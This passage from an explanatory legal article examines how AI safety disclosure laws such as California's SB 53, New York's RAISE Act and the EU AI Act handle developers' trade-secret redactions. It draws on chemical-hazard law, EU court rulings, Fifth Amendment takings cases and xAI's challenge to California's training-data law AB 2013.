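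Musser suggests relying less on disclosure. A state could set a numerical standard that models must meet, or hold developers liable for harm, without publishing how the models work. For example, if the law limited how often safeguards could fail, the public would have less need to read each developer's test results. But someone would still have to check those results, and legislators in both states have so far found it easier to agree on transparency than on safety standards.

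### Contesting secrecy under chemical-hazard law

Hattingh points to US law on hazardous chemicals, under which a company may have to defend its trade-secret claims. Congress passed the main federal statute, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The act requires companies to report the hazardous chemicals at their sites.

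Under section 322 of the act, a company can keep a chemical's specific identity secret, but it must name the general class of chemical instead. It must also send the full information to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with an explanation of why the identity is a trade secret. The company has to show that:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the identity confidential;
- no other law requires it to disclose the identity to the public;
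- disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- competitors could not readily discover the identity by reverse engineering.

Anyone can petition the EPA to disclose the chemical's identity, and the agency can also start a review itself. It first decides whether the company's explanation would justify secrecy if it were true. If so, the company has 30 days to supply detailed evidence, and the EPA then determines whether the claim is true. The losing side can go to court. A company that makes a frivolous claim risks a fine, which Congress originally set at $25,000.

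This system lets a resident who suspects a false claim start a review without having seen the secret, which the AI laws do not. The company then has to support its claim with evidence. Under SB 53, a resident must rely on the Attorney General to decide to investigate.

A similar system for AI would need broader rules, because the chemical law lets companies hide only one kind of fact, while a safety framework might contain secrets about testing, security and staffing. The system would also need a way to prevent an unmanageable number of petitions, perhaps by requiring each petitioner to identify a particular redaction and explain what is wrong with the developer's note.

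The EPA's review also doesn't include Hattingh's public-interest exception. If a chemical's identity is a real trade secret, the company can keep it from the public, however useful disclosure would be. But the act lets a doctor treating someone exposed to the chemical obtain its identity, normally after promising to keep it confidential. In an emergency, the doctor can get it before signing anything. An AI law could give redacted safety information to people who need it to prevent harm, such as a hospital using the model, without publishing it.

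### The EU Court of Justice on secrecy claims

EU courts have also been reluctant to let companies decide whether their own secrecy claims are valid. The EU's Court of Justice decided *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract after an automated credit check, and CK asked the credit-scoring company how it had reached its assessment. EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions like this one, but the company said that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets.

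The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the individual's right to know and decides how much to disclose. A country can't pass a law that automatically favours the trade secret. The company's explanation to the customer must also be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

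Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that the same approach should apply to the AI Act's public summary of training content. A provider would have to prove that publishing a detail would reveal a trade secret and that secrecy was necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would give a reasoned decision, which the provider could challenge in court. Even if the provider won, it would still have to publish general information about the data, such as its sources, languages and dates.

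In *Antea Polska* (2022), a case about public contracts, the Court of Justice held that a public body can't simply accept a bidder's claim that part of its bid is a trade secret. The body must ask for evidence and make its own assessment. Even if the information deserves protection, the body must disclose its essential content in a neutral form as far as possible, for example in a summary.

The argument is weaker for the safety summaries under the EU Code. CK had a legal right to an explanation of a decision about them, and a losing bidder has a right to challenge the award of a contract. The AI Act gives the public no comparable right to a developer's risk assessment, so a researcher can't rely on *CK* alone to obtain a fuller safety summary.

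The AI Office is still well placed to review what signatories leave out, because it has their full Frameworks and Model Reports. It could compare a public summary with the full document and tell the signatory that omitting a fact undermined the assessment or mitigation of systemic risk. The Code doesn't set out a procedure for such a review or let outsiders demand a decision, so the AI Office would have to act on its own initiative.

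Gauci fears that companies could use Article 78 of the AI Act to delay regulators' access to information indefinitely. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a secrecy claim, after which the regulator would automatically get access in a secure environment. Margoni and King read Article 78 as restricting what authorities pass on, not what they receive. Their reading fits the wording better, but a deadline like Gauci's could still be useful in disputes about what a company must publish.

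### Redaction clauses in other American bills

According to Hattingh, the Illinois and Michigan bills of 2025 also let developers redact trade secrets if they described and justified the redactions. The state's Attorney General could request the unredacted text but did not have to. Neither bill specified what would happen if the Attorney General disagreed with a redaction.

Both bills would also have required a developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year to check its compliance with its own safety protocol and with the redaction rules. The auditor would have seen the redacted text, and so could have exposed an obviously false claim. Hattingh doubts that the audit would have settled closer cases. Deciding whether something is a trade secret takes evidence and legal argument, and an auditor the developer had chosen for a much broader job might have lacked the expertise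 or interest to do it.

Hattingh also describes a federal bill that came closer to his public-interest exception. It offered AI developers protection from some lawsuits if they published information about their products. They could redact trade secrets only if the secrets were "unrelated to the safety" of the product. His description fits the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025.

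That wording is stricter than Hattingh's proposal. Almost any fact about how a developer tests a model relates to safety, even if the public doesn't need it, so a developer could rarely redact such a fact as a trade secret. But developers who preferred secrecy could opt out by giving up the bill's protection from lawsuits. That choice makes the bill easier to defend under the Constitution than a compulsory rule.

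### When forced disclosure is a taking

Because trade secrets count as property under the Fifth Amendment, a law that forces a company to publish one can be a "taking" that requires compensation. According to Musser, courts may first ask whether the law eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property, which would be a taking in itself. If it doesn't, they consider three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978): how much value the owner loses, whether the law interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property.

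In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court based most of its decision on the confidentiality Monsanto could expect. It divided the company's data into three groups according to what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted them to the EPA.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No |
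| From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, under certain conditions |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only limited secrecy, with rules for disclosing health and safety data | No |

According to the court's summary in LSU Law Center's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a company could not reasonably expect secrecy for the earliest data without "an express promise". A criminal law against leaks by government employees was not such a promise. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, writing in her partial dissent (reproduced by the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute) that publishing the earliest data would also have been a taking.

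According to Justia's summary, the court found that disclosing data from the middle period "may constitute a taking under certain conditions". The pesticide law survived because Monsanto could seek compensation. Musser notes that the company first had to go to arbitration to value its secrets. Hattingh overstates the decision in writing that the court struck down part of the law.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) concerned a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies list each brand's ingredients by relative amount, according to vLex's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*. The court found a taking even though the state had never promised to keep the lists secret.

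The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought that publishing a secret always destroys the whole property right. The other would have applied that rule only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) adds that the law was poorly tailored to protecting health, and that Massachusetts gave the companies no substantial benefit in return for the lists, because being allowed to sell a legal product was not enough. Musser says the court invalidated the entire statute because it provided no way to obtain compensation.

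Under these cases, Hattingh's proposed review procedure should be fairly safe. Confidential review does not destroy a trade secret, and the state takes no property when an official makes a developer restore text that was never a trade secret. Hattingh's other proposal, the public-interest exception, is riskier because it would sometimes force developers to publish real trade secrets.

Suppose California added the exception in 2028. A developer that had created a testing method in 2026 could argue that it invested in the method while SB 53 let it redact trade secrets. Its claim would be weaker than Monsanto's, because California had never received the method or promised to protect it. But the developer could cite *Philip Morris*, in which the court inferred an expectation of secrecy from legal tradition. Courts in California and New York could follow that decision but aren't bound by it, because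 both states are in other federal circuits.

The developer would have a weaker claim for a method it invented in 2029, because it would have known that the state might require publication. Hattingh wants the exception early because each year without it adds to the secrets developers created under the more protective rule.

New York has given developers some warning that their duties may grow. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate text allows the new office to consider further "publication requirements", so a developer can't easily claim that it expected no new ones. But the same law expressly allows trade-secret redactions, and a developer could reasonably expect the office to respect that when it writes new rules.

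Both states have developers submit internal-use summaries "confidentially" and exempt them from public-records law. If a state later published summaries it had received on those terms, any trade secrets in them would closely resemble Monsanto's data from the middle period.

To reduce the risk, states could follow Musser's recommendations to tell companies clearly whether their submissions may later be published, and to offer arbitration so that a dispute leads to payment instead of the loss of the whole law. Hattingh suggests offering a benefit, such as registration or legal protection, in return for disclosure. Some scholars object that the government can't make companies give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence. Courts have sometimes upheld emergency measures without requiring compensation, and they give states more freedom to protect public health. A law aimed at catastrophic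 risk might be easier to defend on both grounds.

A state might have to pay a great deal in compensation for disclosing a testing method that saves a competitor months of work, and it might decide that the public could do without the details. That would favour a narrow exception for results and other facts that readers need, with more limited access to the methods behind them.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

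A case now before a federal appeals court could affect how much disclosure states can require. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the data's sources, the number of data points and whether the data contain copyrighted material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

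xAI sued California in December 2025. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it claimed that having to reveal the sources, sizes and types of its datasets was a taking in itself. It also argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak.

AB 2013 is easier to challenge on trade-secret grounds than SB 53. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) describes SB 53's permission to redact trade secrets as a "safety valve" that makes a takings claim less likely to succeed. He also notes that AB 2013 covers models released before it passed, which could strengthen xAI's argument about expectations. Narrowing a redaction clause therefore gives the public more information but makes the law easier to challenge in court.

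On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his view that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but that xAI had described its own in a "generalized, abstract" way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which makes it harder to argue that compliance necessarily reveals valuable secrets.

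An Attorney General challenging a redaction could also use the judge's reasoning. A developer that called an entire testing procedure a trade secret, without identifying what competitors could gain from it, would have the same problem as xAI. The need for secrecy wouldn't excuse a vague claim, because the developer could show the judge the details in a sealed filing.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replied that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. One of the judges,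 Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a win for California would not settle the takings claim. xAI could return to the district court with more specific evidence.

Sokhansanj warns that xAI's First Amendment arguments, if they succeeded, would also call into question the disclosure duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports the same concern among other legal experts. Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, under a lenient test from the 1985 Supreme Court case *Zauderer*. xAI wants a much stricter test, under which California would have to show that its law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal used an intermediate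 test and still found that xAI was unlikely to win.

SB 53's permission to redact trade secrets would protect California much less against the argument that the law forces companies to speak than against the argument that it takes their property. If a court accepted the speech argument against SB 53 as well, developers could stop publishing their safety frameworks altogether rather than redact them.
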